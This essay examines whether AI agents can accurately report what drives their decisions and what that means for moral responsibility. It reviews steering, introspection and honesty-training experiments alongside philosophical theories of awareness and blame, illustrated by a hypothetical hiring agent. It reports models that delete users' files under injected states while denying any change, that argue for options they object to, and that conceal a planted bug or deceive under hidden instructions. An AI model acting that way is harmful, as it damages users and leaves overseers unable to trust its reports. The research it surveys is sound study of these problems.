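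Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. He also tested both Qwen models with an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the models from automatically denying feelings. Each model worked through 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added the pain direction to its activations. He then asked it whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

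A model might answer "pain" for reasons that have nothing to do with access to the injected state, and Ferrara used three controls to rule them out:

- In *sham* runs he injected nothing. These show how often a model claims a change when there has been none.
- He injected *random directions*, scaled to disturb the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction did. A model that registers only the disturbance would respond to these in the same way.
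- In the *text-only* condition the model saw the same conversation, including the answer it had written under the pain direction, but with nothing injected. Those answers could be odd (one included the phrase "help pinpoint where I am stupid"), so a model might infer its state by reading them, as any other reader could.

A model's reports can be attributed to the injected state only to the extent that they exceed what it reports from the text alone, and for pain there was almost no excess. Across three wordings of the question and four injection strengths, the 7B and 8B models named pain in only one of 36 combinations. In that one, Llama named pain on 4 of 120 trials, and on 3 of the same 120 when given only the text. The 32B model never named it in 2,880 trials. Without its adapter, the 32B model answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports.

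The information was still present when the model answered. Ferrara trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the last token before the report, and it distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The same procedure was 58% to 77% accurate on activations from the text-only condition.

The state also changed the models' choices. Ferrara had the 32B model choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. The model never deleted the photographs when nothing was injected. It deleted them in 80% of trials under the pain direction (83% with the adapter) and in 29% under a sadness direction of the same size (16% with the adapter). In another version of the task, one button was said to relieve the model's pain but deleted the user's files, and the other did nothing. The 32B model without its adapter chose to delete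 the files in 38% of trials under the pain direction. Ferrara asked it about its state after each choice in this version, and it never named pain.

The size of these effects depends on the set-up. In the version with the promise of relief, the model deleted the files in 67% of trials when the harmful button came first in the description and in 9% when it came second. In the same version, sadness produced harmful choices at least as often as pain did. Both results weaken the claim that the pain direction has a special effect on behaviour, but not the finding that a model can act very differently under an injected state and report nothing.

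One objection is that Ferrara asked the question too late, after he had stopped injecting the state into the model's current computation. He therefore repeated the test with the direction active throughout the question and the answer. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of reports, but it did so just as often when he asked it to judge the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else. The direction was affecting the model's writing in general, so its mentions of pain were not evidence about its own state.

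Ferrara also gave the strongly steered answers to a model with nothing injected and presented them as another writer's work. This model identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on which model had written them. So an outside reader could detect a state from a model's writing even though the model rarely reported that state when asked about itself.

Some injected states affect the models' reports more than pain does. While Ferrara kept the injection active, the models named sadness or fear more often about themselves than about the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons. In the Qwen models, injecting joy, calm or topics such as the ocean slightly raised the probability of the matching label. Ferrara doesn't know why pain has less effect. Sentences about one's own pain move the activations about twice as far along the pain direction as sentences about someone else's, so the direction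 doesn't simply mark pain as a topic.

These results come from open models in two families, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models might report more. An injected state may also be a poor substitute for a learned one. A researcher adds the same vector at every token, and nothing in the model's training taught it to put that vector into words. A preference learned in training might be better connected to the processes that produce the model's reports. To test this, researchers need a learned preference whose content they already know.

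### When a report shares its cause with the decision

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, created such preferences by training models to choose on behalf of invented characters. A character might be choosing between two washing machines or two hotels, each with five attributes such as noise and price. The researchers gave every character random weights for the attributes and calculated which option the character should prefer:

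$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \cdot \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is the character's weight for it, which can be negative. The training examples contained only pairs of options and the right choice, not the weights. The model could not infer the weights from common sense, since a character might prefer noisy options, for example.

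After training, the researchers compared three sets of weights. The *target* weights $p$ are those they had assigned. The *behavioural* weights $\hat{p}$ are those that best explain the model's choices. The *reported* weights $\tilde{p}$ are those the model gave when asked, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighs each attribute. The correlation between $\hat{p}$ and $p$ measures how well the model learned to decide, and the correlation between $\hat{p}$ and $\tilde{p}$ measures what the researchers call *faithfulness*, or how accurately the model describes its own decisions.

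Qwen3 32B learned to make good decisions long before it could describe them accurately. A third of the way through the training examined, its decisions correlated 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its decisions. By the end, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned the choices about equally well but never described them accurately, and the final reports of the 4B and 8B models correlated negatively with their decisions.

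This is the closest experimental counterpart to the hiring agent's preference for certain schools, which also came from training examples and was never written down. It suggests that an agent can reliably apply a learned preference for some time before it can state it, and that how well it does the task is a poor guide to whether it can state the preference yet. The gap narrowed when the researchers let the 32B model reason in writing before it answered. Its reports were then comparatively accurate throughout training, although the researchers tried this on only one training run.

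To find what had changed inside the network, Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adapter's contribution layer by layer. The faithful version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. They suspect that the network can put a preference into words only if the preference is available in an early enough layer. To test this, they trained a 14B model that had never learned to report accurately, changing only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they let all the layers change.

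The researchers built 32 pairs of models to find out whether the accurate reports were also grounded. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data and made decisions equally well, but one started from the faithful version and the other from the unfaithful one. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the decision and how much to the report. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns, the similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

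As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much performance on the other task this restored. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share. So in the faithful models, much of what produced the decision also produced the description of it, as grounding requires.

The method can't yet certify that an individual agent's reports are faithful, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues say that low similarity is not strong evidence against faithfulness. They also raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are accurate but come from a process unconnected to its decisions. Their untrained models may have been mild examples. Before learning any character's preferences, all but the smallest described their choices better than chance, probably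 because the same common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. Such an agent would keep giving common-sense explanations even if its choices no longer followed common sense.

### An objection the model does not voice

A model sometimes seems to have access to something relevant that it leaves out of its answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, where neither choice was obviously right. When it had a clear preference, they wrote the opening of its answer so that it chose the other option. Immediately after this opening, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout. It appeared much less when the opening matched the model's preference.

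The model almost never expressed that reservation. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen, and in nearly all the others it stopped. When the opening instead contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital of a country, or gave another person an implausible preference, the model corrected itself or stopped nearly every time. It defended the error in only 3% of cases.

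Reading "BUT" as an objection takes some interpretation, and the researchers did not show that it affected what followed. Still, the J-lens picks out content that the model could put into words, so this differs from a state that the model cannot name at all. The experiment also resembles a common way of using agents. The hiring agent, for example, marks an application "reject" and then writes its explanation. If something in the network counted against the verdict, the agent might defend the verdict anyway, as Sonnet 4.5 defended choices it had not made, and its explanation would read like that of an agent with no reservations.

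### Can training bring more within reach of report?

The most direct approach is to train a model on correct reports. Ferrara did this with a small adapter and 80 tasks, keeping the text identical in every condition so that only the injected state could reveal the right answer. On 40 new tasks, the models named the state correctly every time. This worked for both the 32B model without its earlier adapter and the smaller models.

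But the models learned a narrow skill. Ferrara trained the two smaller models on six directions and tested them on five others. Under the wording he had used in training, Qwen named the new states correctly at most 6% of the time, and Llama never did. Qwen always reported sadness as pain, the most similar state it had a label for. The training may also have built a new route from the state to the report instead of opening an existing one.

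This method requires someone to know the right answer in order to train the model to give it. A developer who already knew about the hiring agent's preference for certain schools could train the agent to mention it, but would do better to remove it. Atkinson and colleagues' results are more promising here because accurate reports emerged without anyone supplying examples of them, though so far only for simple invented preferences.

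Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried a method called *counterfactual reflection training*, which doesn't require the model to describe a hidden state. They interrupted about ten thousand partly finished tasks, each at a random point, with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an answer with a selection of ethical principles in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. They trained it only on these reflections, never on how to continue the task. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the same representations it uses to speak, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it acts when it isn't interrupted.

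The researchers tested the result on two sets of situations, with no interruptions. In the first set, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly planted one, and the model had to summarise progress. In the second, hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn larger fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception. They also removed the J-lens directions for ethical words such as "honestly" and "truth" to see whether the improvement depended on them.

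| Dishonesty score | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the words undid almost all of the improvement, so the training seems to have worked by making those concepts active while the model did its task. With hidden instructions, removing the words undid only part of the improvement, so the rest must depend on concepts missing from the researchers' list or on changes that the J-lens does not detect.

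This is good evidence that training can make a model more candid about information it can already access, since the planted bug and the hidden instructions were both in text the model had read. The scores do not measure whether the model became better at reporting processes inside its own network, so they give no reason to expect the same training to make the hiring agent mention a preference it cannot detect. The training might lead the agent to admit that it had relied on second-hand notes about the employer's past decisions, and the applicant would then at least know where to look.

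### Four cases that matter for responsibility

An influence on an agent's behaviour can stand in several relations to what the agent says about it.

| Case | What it means | Experimental example | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The influence cannot shape a report under the questions tried | The 32B model deletes files under the pain direction and never names pain | No question about its reasons gets the agent to mention the schools |
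| Access without report | The agent could report the influence but leaves it out | Sonnet 4.5 argues for an option while "BUT" is active inside it | The agent would mention the schools if the form allowed two reasons |
| False report | The agent names a cause that was not the real one | Qwen detects an injection and says "apple" | The agent blames the applicant's lack of budget experience |
| Grounded report | The influence itself causes an accurate description of it | Atkinson and colleagues' faithful models, as a group | The agent says that the schools counted, because they did |

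An agent may lack access to a state that a probe can read. Ferrara's models had the relevant information in their activations up to the last layer but could not use it to answer a direct question. A different question might have elicited it.

A false report can accompany either of the silent cases. If the hiring agent has no access to its preference for certain schools, its remark about budgets is a confabulation. If it could name the schools but cites budgets instead, the remark is closer to deception. Better questions and incentives can bring out a preference the agent is withholding, but not one it has no access to. To find that, the employer has to test the agent's behaviour or have someone examine its workings.

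False reports also do harm. The rejected applicant may spend a year gaining budget experience that would not have changed the result, and an employer who investigates the complaint will check the wrong thing. An accurate report that isn't grounded causes no such trouble at first, but it is a poor basis for trust because nothing keeps it accurate when the agent's behaviour changes.

An agent can help answer for what it did only if its report is grounded, and then only for the influence the report describes. If the applicant's budget experience counted slightly against them, the agent could truthfully report that it mattered. But its report would be false if it presented this as the reason for the rejection, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the wording.

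## Must an agent be aware of what moves it in order to be responsible?

An agent that cannot explain its decision accurately may still deserve blame for it. Ordinary practice is mixed on whether unawareness is an excuse. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, note that people excuse someone who bumps into them and says "I didn't see you there". But a person who forgets a friend's birthday feels guilty and apologises, although she was unaware too. Philosophers have built opposing theories on these two reactions. The theories are about people, but they depend largely on how information moves through a mind, so they also have consequences for an artificial agent if it can be responsible for anything, which is a separate dispute.

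### Levy's consciousness thesis

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), gives the fullest defence of the view that awareness is necessary for responsibility. According to his *consciousness thesis*, people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. He does not think awareness is enough, and he believes, for separate reasons to do with luck, that nobody ever truly deserves blame. He hoped that the consciousness thesis, being more modest, would persuade more people and so reduce unjust blame.

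Levy uses "consciousness" to mean roughly what Block calls access consciousness. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso 2015) explains that the information must be *personally available*, which means that the agent can easily retrieve it for use in reasoning and that it is already influencing what the agent thinks or does. Retrieval is easy if many ordinary cues would bring the information to mind without a leading question. Levy accepts global workspace theory, so he thinks that in people the personally available information is the information that the workspace broadcasts to many parts of the mind, although his definition does not require this broadcast.

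Levy holds that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of facts that make it good or bad. He does not require them to be aware of everything that influences them, since nobody could then be responsible for anything. They need to be aware of only some of the relevant facts, as they take them to be, but they must be aware of them under an appropriate description. Suppose a nurse injects poison from a vial mislabelled as medicine. She knows that she is injecting the vial's contents, but not that they are poison, so she does not meet Levy's condition for blame.

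On Levy's view, a hidden cause excuses people only if it leaves them unaware of what makes their act wrong. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of the students told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. The students may not have realised how strongly the hurry was affecting them, but they apparently knew that they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, so Levy counts them as responsible. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, accepts Levy's thesis but thinks it means that people are excused more often than they suppose.

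Levy's argument for the thesis has four premises:

1. *Checking.* Agents can check information against the full range of their beliefs, values and goals only if it is broadcast.
2. *Expression.* If an agent has not checked a fact in this way, its act does not express its stance on that fact.
3. *Control.* If an agent has not checked a fact in this way, it also lacks full control over that aspect of the act.
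4. *Grounds.* An agent is directly responsible for what makes an act good or bad only if the act expresses the agent's stance on it or the agent controls it.

It follows that an agent is not directly responsible for an act if it was unaware of the act's moral significance. The agent could still be indirectly responsible through an earlier choice, such as choosing not to find out.

The fourth premise combines two families of theory. According to *real-self* theories, people are responsible for acts that express who they are, and according to *control* theories, they are responsible for acts they control. Many philosophers in both families deny that responsibility requires consciousness, but Levy argues that their own theories commit them to it. He takes a person's stance to be the totality of her attitudes, so one attitude that acts unchecked by the others cannot represent it. For control,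 he uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's fairly undemanding standard of *guidance control*, which requires that the process behind an act be regularly receptive to reasons, including moral ones, and able to change the act in response. Levy thinks an unbroadcast process does not meet this standard because it responds to too narrow a range of cues.

### A killing during sleep

In the small hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people. Parks had lost his job after stealing about $30,000 from his employer, but his parents-in-law had supported him and he got on well with them.

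Parks claimed that he had been sleepwalking throughout. Five medical experts testified for him and agreed that sleepwalking is not an illness and that a sleepwalker cannot think, reflect or act voluntarily. One said that the cortex, the part of the brain that controls thought and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma" during the stage of sleep in which sleepwalking occurs. The prosecution called no experts to contradict them. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the trial judge acquitted him of attempted murder.

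In *R. v. Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide how the law should classify sleepwalking. If it came from a "disease of the mind", the right verdict was not guilty by reason of insanity, which could lead to detention, but if it was *non-insane automatism*, Parks was entitled to a full acquittal. All eight judges upheld the acquittal, although two of them wanted the trial judge to consider an order to keep the peace. Justice La Forest explained that automatism concerns the requirement that a crime involve a voluntary act. The prosecution has to prove that the act was voluntary, so someone who raises automatism is, strictly speaking, denying that there was a crime rather than offering an excuse for one. The judges added that sleepwalking might count as a disease of the mind in another case with different evidence.

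The ruling fits Levy's consciousness thesis but gives it little support. On the evidence, Parks did nothing voluntarily that night. The thesis also excuses people who are awake and act deliberately but are unaware of one morally important fact, and the judges had no reason to consider such people. To cover both cases, Levy needs to explain what Parks and these people both lack.

Levy attributes Parks's behaviour to *action scripts*, chains of movements that practice has made automatic, such as changing gear. Once triggered, a script runs to the end. Scripts can support surprisingly complex behaviour. Levy describes a woman who got out of bed after taking a sleeping pill, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks. She remembered none of it. But a script responds only to the cues that practice has built into it. Parks could follow the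 streets, but he was not aware that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop, so these facts never interacted with his beliefs and concerns. Levy concludes that the attack did not express Parks's stance, and that he did not control it, because the script was not regularly receptive to reasons.

Grant and Spitz (1993), in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, doubt that the behaviour was so mindless. They point out that Parks drove to a particular house and attacked two particular people, and they criticise the Chief Justice for never asking whether a "directed, if not conscious" mind was at work. If they are right, unconscious processing can be more flexible than a script. But they infer this from the pattern of events, and their inference has to be weighed against expert testimony that went unchallenged at trial.

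King and Carruthers accept that Parks was asleep but give a different reason for excusing him. Studies of sleepwalkers' brains show activity in pathways that control movement, while most of the cortex is shut down, including areas needed for making decisions, and so is most of the network that evaluates things as good or bad. Parks's actions therefore bypassed his values and his capacity to decide, which would excuse him even if consciousness were not necessary for responsibility. We cannot tell from this case which explanation is right, because sleep removed both awareness and evaluation. A better test would be a person who is awake but unaware of how her values are influencing her conduct.

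### Acting on attitudes one doesn't recognise

Nomy Arpaly's example of a person who is unaware of what moves him is Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has the chance to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to men hunting for him. Huck shares the morality of his time and believes he ought to do it, but he can't bring himself to. Arpaly thinks Huck is responding to Jim's humanity without realising it, and that he deserves praise because protecting Jim shows what he cares about.

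Arpaly disagrees with Levy about the expression premise. She thinks an act can express someone's concern for another person even if he has never consciously compared that concern with his other attitudes. Huck is a particularly awkward case for Levy, because the attitude Huck did examine consciously, his belief that he ought to turn Jim in, was the bad one. But Arpaly's view has an awkward consequence too. If Huck deserves credit for sympathy he doesn't recognise, then a man who sincerely believes in equality must deserve blame when contempt he doesn't recognise leads him to treat someone badly.

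Levy, in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, warns against relying on intuitions about some cases of this kind. He thinks that people's intuitions about blame respond to beliefs and desires, which affect behaviour systematically. Some hidden influences are much less systematic. In one experiment, a label reading "not poison" bothered participants because the process behind their unease had failed to register the "not". Levy suspects that when people judge someone who acted on such an influence, they imagine a hidden belief in its place and blame the person for that belief. This is a good reason for caution about unsystematic hidden influences, but a weaker one in Huck's case, since his sympathy for Jim seems to be an ordinary human attitude that he has failed to identify.

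Angela Smith holds that forgetting a close friend's birthday can express a judgement about the friendship, because what people notice and remember depends partly on what they judge to be important. The friend can reasonably ask, "Don't I matter to you?" For Smith, being responsible for an attitude means that others can fairly ask for a justification of it. That request can be fair even if the person has no accurate answer ready, so responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on an accurate self-report.

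Smith also rejects the expression premise, but part of her dispute with Levy is about whether expression is enough to make someone blameworthy. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005), Levy discusses Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. Using this distinction, someone could accept that forgetting the birthday reveals something about a person and still deny that she deserves blame for it. Smith rejects this position because she does not think attributability and accountability are separate kinds of responsibility.

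George Sher gives the example of a person who forgets that her dog is in the car on a hot day. She may love the dog, so her forgetting is unlikely to express a judgement that the dog doesn't matter. Her blame is also hard to trace to an earlier decision, because taking a dog on errands is much less bad than leaving it in a hot car. Sher argues in *Who Knew?* (2009) that her responsibility depends on why she was unaware. She can be responsible if she had evidence of the danger, her failure to recognise it fell below a standard that applied to her, and the failure came from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is.

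This mainly challenges the fourth premise, because it grounds responsibility in something other than expression or conscious control. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, a reply to Levy, Sher distinguishes his position from *attributionism*, the family of views that includes Arpaly's and Smith's. He also argues that acts people do not consciously choose can be within their control in a relevant sense, though he concedes that this is an awkward use of "control". His view explains why good intentions do not always excuse a careless person, but it can seem harsh because people do not choose to have wandering minds.

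### Evaluation before awareness

King and Carruthers agree with Levy about what consciousness does but deny that responsibility requires it. Their disagreement is clearest in one of Levy's examples. A woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks a necklace because her husband gave it to her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date influences what she does, but she has missed many reminders over the past week, so that knowledge is not easy for her to retrieve. Levy concludes that the information is not personally available and that she is not responsible for forgetting.

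King and Carruthers ask why the information did not become conscious. They describe two brain networks that compete for attention. One keeps attention on the current task. The other, which they call the *relevance network*, monitors things outside attention, including newly stirred memories, and evaluates them against the person's standing goals and values. This is how someone absorbed in conversation at a party can notice her own name from across the room. So a person's values help determine what enters consciousness.

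The woman may therefore have forgotten the anniversary because it did not matter enough to her to get her attention. King and Carruthers think this makes some blame reasonable, and how much depends on what held her attention instead. If it was a crisis at work, her husband should be understanding. He could reasonably be less understanding if she was preoccupied with her fantasy football team.

King and Carruthers's account contradicts at least the strong form of the checking premise, because in their account some checking happens before anything is broadcast. They concede that conscious reflection brings in a wider range of beliefs and values, which is why they think a cruel remark is usually worse if the speaker planned it. Both sides therefore accept that consciousness improves the check, but they disagree about how thorough the check has to be. Levy needs it to involve nearly all of a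 person's attitudes. He has not shown why a narrower check against some of her central values could never express where she stands.

King and Carruthers's account is hard to apply, however, because usually nobody can tell whether the forgotten memory became active. The woman's forgetting reflects her values only if the memory became active and lost the competition. If nothing activated it, the relevance network had nothing to evaluate. They accept this in the much more serious case of a parent who forgets a child in a hot car. If the parent's mind registered the risk and kept attention on a meeting anyway, they draw the unsettling conclusion that the parent may have lacked proper concern for the child at that moment. If the risk never registered, the forgetting doesn't reveal a lack of concern.

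The distinction could also matter in criminal law. A *reckless* person knowingly disregards a serious risk, while a *negligent* person fails to notice one they should have noticed. King and Carruthers suggest that someone whose mind registers a risk and unconsciously dismisses it falls between the two.

In an earlier paper, King and Carruthers took a more radical position. They argued that people are never conscious of their own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, so a theory of responsibility cannot require them to be. Levy replied in *A role for consciousness after all* that their evidence should not worry philosophers. In their later argument, King and Carruthers do not rely on the claim that attitudes are never conscious, and they accept that people sometimes decide after conscious reflection.

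### Attitudes that could become conscious

A review of Levy's book in The Philosophers' Magazine offers real-self theories another reply. Many attitudes that are not being broadcast could be. If a man cared enough about equality, he would presumably bring his sexist attitudes to mind, examine them and try to change them. If he has not, his other attitudes may implicitly approve of the sexism, which would make it partly his own. Control theorists could likewise say that an attitude is under his control if he would revise it once he had a good enough reason to examine it.

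This reply is aimed at the expression and control premises. On this view, the check need not have taken place, as long as it would have if the person's other attitudes had called for it. This is closer to Levy's view than it first appears, because his definition of personal availability already covers information that the person is not thinking about but that ordinary cues would bring to mind. The two views differ over attitudes that someone would discover only by making an effort or answering a pointed question.

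The reply that "he would have noticed if he had cared" works only if caring would lead him to look and looking would reveal the attitude. If a person has no way to become aware of an attitude, he will fail to find it even if he cares a great deal about fairness, so his failure is not evidence of what he values.

The review also disputes Levy's claim that many unconscious attitudes have no moral content because they are only beliefs about which things tend to go together. Its example is a man who systematically pursues his own interests at the expense of others and never reflects on why. Whatever drives him probably includes an objectionable stance towards other people, which would reflect badly on him even if he couldn't describe it.

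### What the theories imply for the hiring agent

Levy's thesis does not require experience, so the hiring agent could in principle satisfy it. His account of why consciousness matters is harder to apply to the agent because he bases it on how human minds work. He thinks that in people, the processes that respond flexibly to reasons are those whose contents are broadcast. A network, however, may respond to reasons that it cannot report. For example, the Qwen3 32B model that Atkinson and colleagues studied could apply its learned preferences well before it could describe them.

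In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy allows that people can control things they are not aware of. His examples are a wit who surprises himself with his own jokes and a tennis player who adjusts to the surface, the weather and her opponent without being aware of every adjustment. Both exercise control because their behaviour responds systematically to relevant reasons. Levy denies that a man who unknowingly favours male applicants has such control over the sexism of his choice, because the process that biases him does not respond to the considerations that make the choice sexist.

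The hiring agent's preference for certain schools might add a fixed bonus whenever a favoured name appears. Levy could then easily treat it like one of Parks's scripts. But the preference might instead count for a lot with recent graduates, fade as applicants gain experience, and disappear for jobs unrelated to what the schools teach. It would then be systematic and sensitive to reasons, much like the tennis player's adjustments.

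Even then, Levy could say that the agent controlled how it used schools to predict performance but did not control the unfairness of the result. To test this, someone would have to give the agent reasons that bear on fairness, such as evidence that graduates of other schools do equally well, and see whether its preference weakened. If the preference never weakened, Levy's account of control would excuse the agent. If it usually weakened but did not in this applicant's case, the agent would meet the standard of regular receptivity that Levy borrows from Fischer and Ravizza. His consciousness thesis would still excuse the agent, because the preference is not personally available, but his premise about control would no longer support that verdict. Levy does not face this conflict with people, because he thinks that personal availability and control occur together in them.

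His opponents would ask different things about the same preference:

- **Arpaly** would ask whether it shows what the agent cares about. A preference that persists when it is plainly unfair might show indifference to fairness, but only if the agent can care about anything.
- **Smith** would ask whether it depends on the agent's judgement. If it would weaken once the agent judged the schools irrelevant, the applicant could fairly demand a justification. A fixed bonus that survived any change of judgement would be more like a reflex.
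- **Sher** would ask why the agent was unaware. The preference is part of its settled make-up, but the agent sees one application at a time and may never have had evidence of a pattern. Without such evidence, it does not meet his conditions.
- **King and Carruthers** would ask whether it works through the agent's evaluation of applicants or bypasses it. If the school's name enters the same weighing as experience and qualifications, the agent has misjudged the applicant. If a separate circuit links the name directly to the verdict, the agent has a better excuse.

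The reply that an attitude could have been broadcast depends on how the network works. An agent that cared about fairness might have found its preference for certain schools if that preference is like Sonnet 4.5's count of characters, which entered the J-space once someone asked about it. But if the preference is like the pain direction, which Ferrara's models rarely named, failing to find it is no evidence that the agent was indifferent to fairness.

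Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, thinks the weak point of Levy's argument is his definition of consciousness, and describes two groups of philosophers who would reject it. *Illusionists* hold that an agent has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour, whether or not it can report them. They could say that the hiring agent believes graduates of the favoured schools are better, and that this belief is its own. *Qualophiles* hold that beliefs depend on experience, and that integrating information is not enough to produce a belief. For them, broadcasting the preference throughout the network would not make it the agent's own belief unless the agent also had experiences.

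On all of these theories, the agent is less to blame for acting on the altered note than for acting on the preference. It knew that it was counting the applicant's six years at a small firm against them, and it took the note to be a true record of the employer's experience. On Levy's view, responsibility depends on the facts as the agent took them to be, so the agent is like the nurse with the mislabelled vial. His opponents have no reason to blame it either, because the distortion came from the nightly program and not from anything the agent valued or judged. They could blame the agent only if it had some reason to doubt the note and should have checked where it came from.

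## Does a duty to find out replace the missing awareness?

Someone may deserve blame for an influence she never noticed if she had reason to check for it and didn't. Her responsibility then depends on what she could and should have found out, rather than on what she was aware of when she acted. Philosophers have developed this idea in detail for *implicit bias*, the best-studied case of people acting on attitudes they don't report.

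In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, Holroyd defines an implicit bias as an automatic association between a social group and a negative quality or stereotype, which can influence a person's judgement without her awareness. People who sincerely reject prejudice can have such associations. Holroyd cites research in which people rated the same CV less favourably under a woman's name than under a man's.

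### How well do people know their own biases?

Psychologists look for implicit bias with *implicit measures*, tasks that reveal attitudes without asking about them. In the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a person quickly sorts faces and words to the left or right of a screen. In one round, white faces share a side with positive words and Black faces with negative words, and in another the pairings are reversed. If she is slower when Black faces share a side with positive words, her score indicates a preference for white people. Another measure, *evaluative priming*, shows her a face and then times her as she classifies words as good or bad.

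Scores on implicit measures correlate only weakly with the attitudes people state, at about 0.24 in one meta-analysis, and many researchers concluded that implicit attitudes are unconscious. But Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, explains that the correlation could also be low because people notice their spontaneous reactions but hide them, or reject them as a poor guide to what they really think. Measurement error lowers the correlation too.

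In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues tested awareness more directly by asking people to predict their own results. In four studies, participants rated their feelings towards several groups, predicted their scores on five IATs, and then took the tests. The IATs compared Black, Asian and Latino people with white people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. Each participant's five predictions correlated with their five scores at 0.54 on average, compared with 0.20 for their ratings of feelings. Many participants could therefore tell which groups they would react to less favourably, even when they had stated different feelings.

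Participants were worse at judging how their own bias compared with other people's. The correlation across participants between predictions and scores on each test averaged only 0.31. Participants also thought, on average, that they were less biased than the other participants, which cannot be true of the group as a whole.

Participants might have used their knowledge of common prejudices to guess their scores. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) tested this by asking 105 people in Germany to predict their scores on IATs comparing plain bread with croissants, cake and other baked goods. Knowing what most people like should help less here, because tastes in baked goods vary more. Yet participants predicted the pattern of their own scores about as accurately as others had for social groups. They were also more willing to call a preference "moderate" or "strong" than people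 with similar scores for social groups, who tended to call theirs "mild".

The main finding has held up in replications, although Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies in the largest review. That review, *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024), reports an average correlation of 0.56 after a statistical correction, with 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 in online studies.

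*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* provides evidence against awareness from experiments in which participants formed new attitudes in the laboratory. Participants' predictions of their implicit attitudes were moderately related to those attitudes when their stated and implicit attitudes agreed (a standardised coefficient of 0.38), but only weakly when the two diverged (0.11). This suggests that people often infer their implicit attitudes from the attitudes they know they hold. They may know their long-standing reactions better than newly created ones. But a sincere egalitarian with an implicit bias has attitudes that diverge, so the weaker result is more relevant to responsibility.

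People are often surprised by their IAT results, but Gödderz finds that they are less surprised if they first paid attention to their reactions. She concludes that these reactions often remain outside awareness until people attend to them. People may therefore be able to discover such a bias by paying attention to their reactions. But if they look and find no bias, that is much weaker evidence about whether they have one. Holroyd cites researchers who found no convincing evidence that people who report acting without bias are less biased.

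### Control over a bias

Holroyd distinguishes between having a bias, being influenced by it, and responding to the knowledge that one is probably biased. Someone could be blameless for acquiring a bias from a sexist culture and still be to blame for what she does about it. Holroyd quotes the philosopher Jennifer Saul, who would not blame people for such a bias if they were completely unaware of it, but would blame them for doing nothing once they knew they were likely to be biased.

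Levy (2016), in *Leverhulme Lecture 2*, argues that in many circumstances people lack the kind of control over a bias's influence that responsibility requires. Holroyd replies that this control doesn't have to be direct. People can't play the piano well just by deciding to, but they can practise, so they have *long-range control* over how well they play. Trying to control bias directly can even backfire, because people who try to suppress a stereotype succeed for a while but often show more bias once they stop trying.

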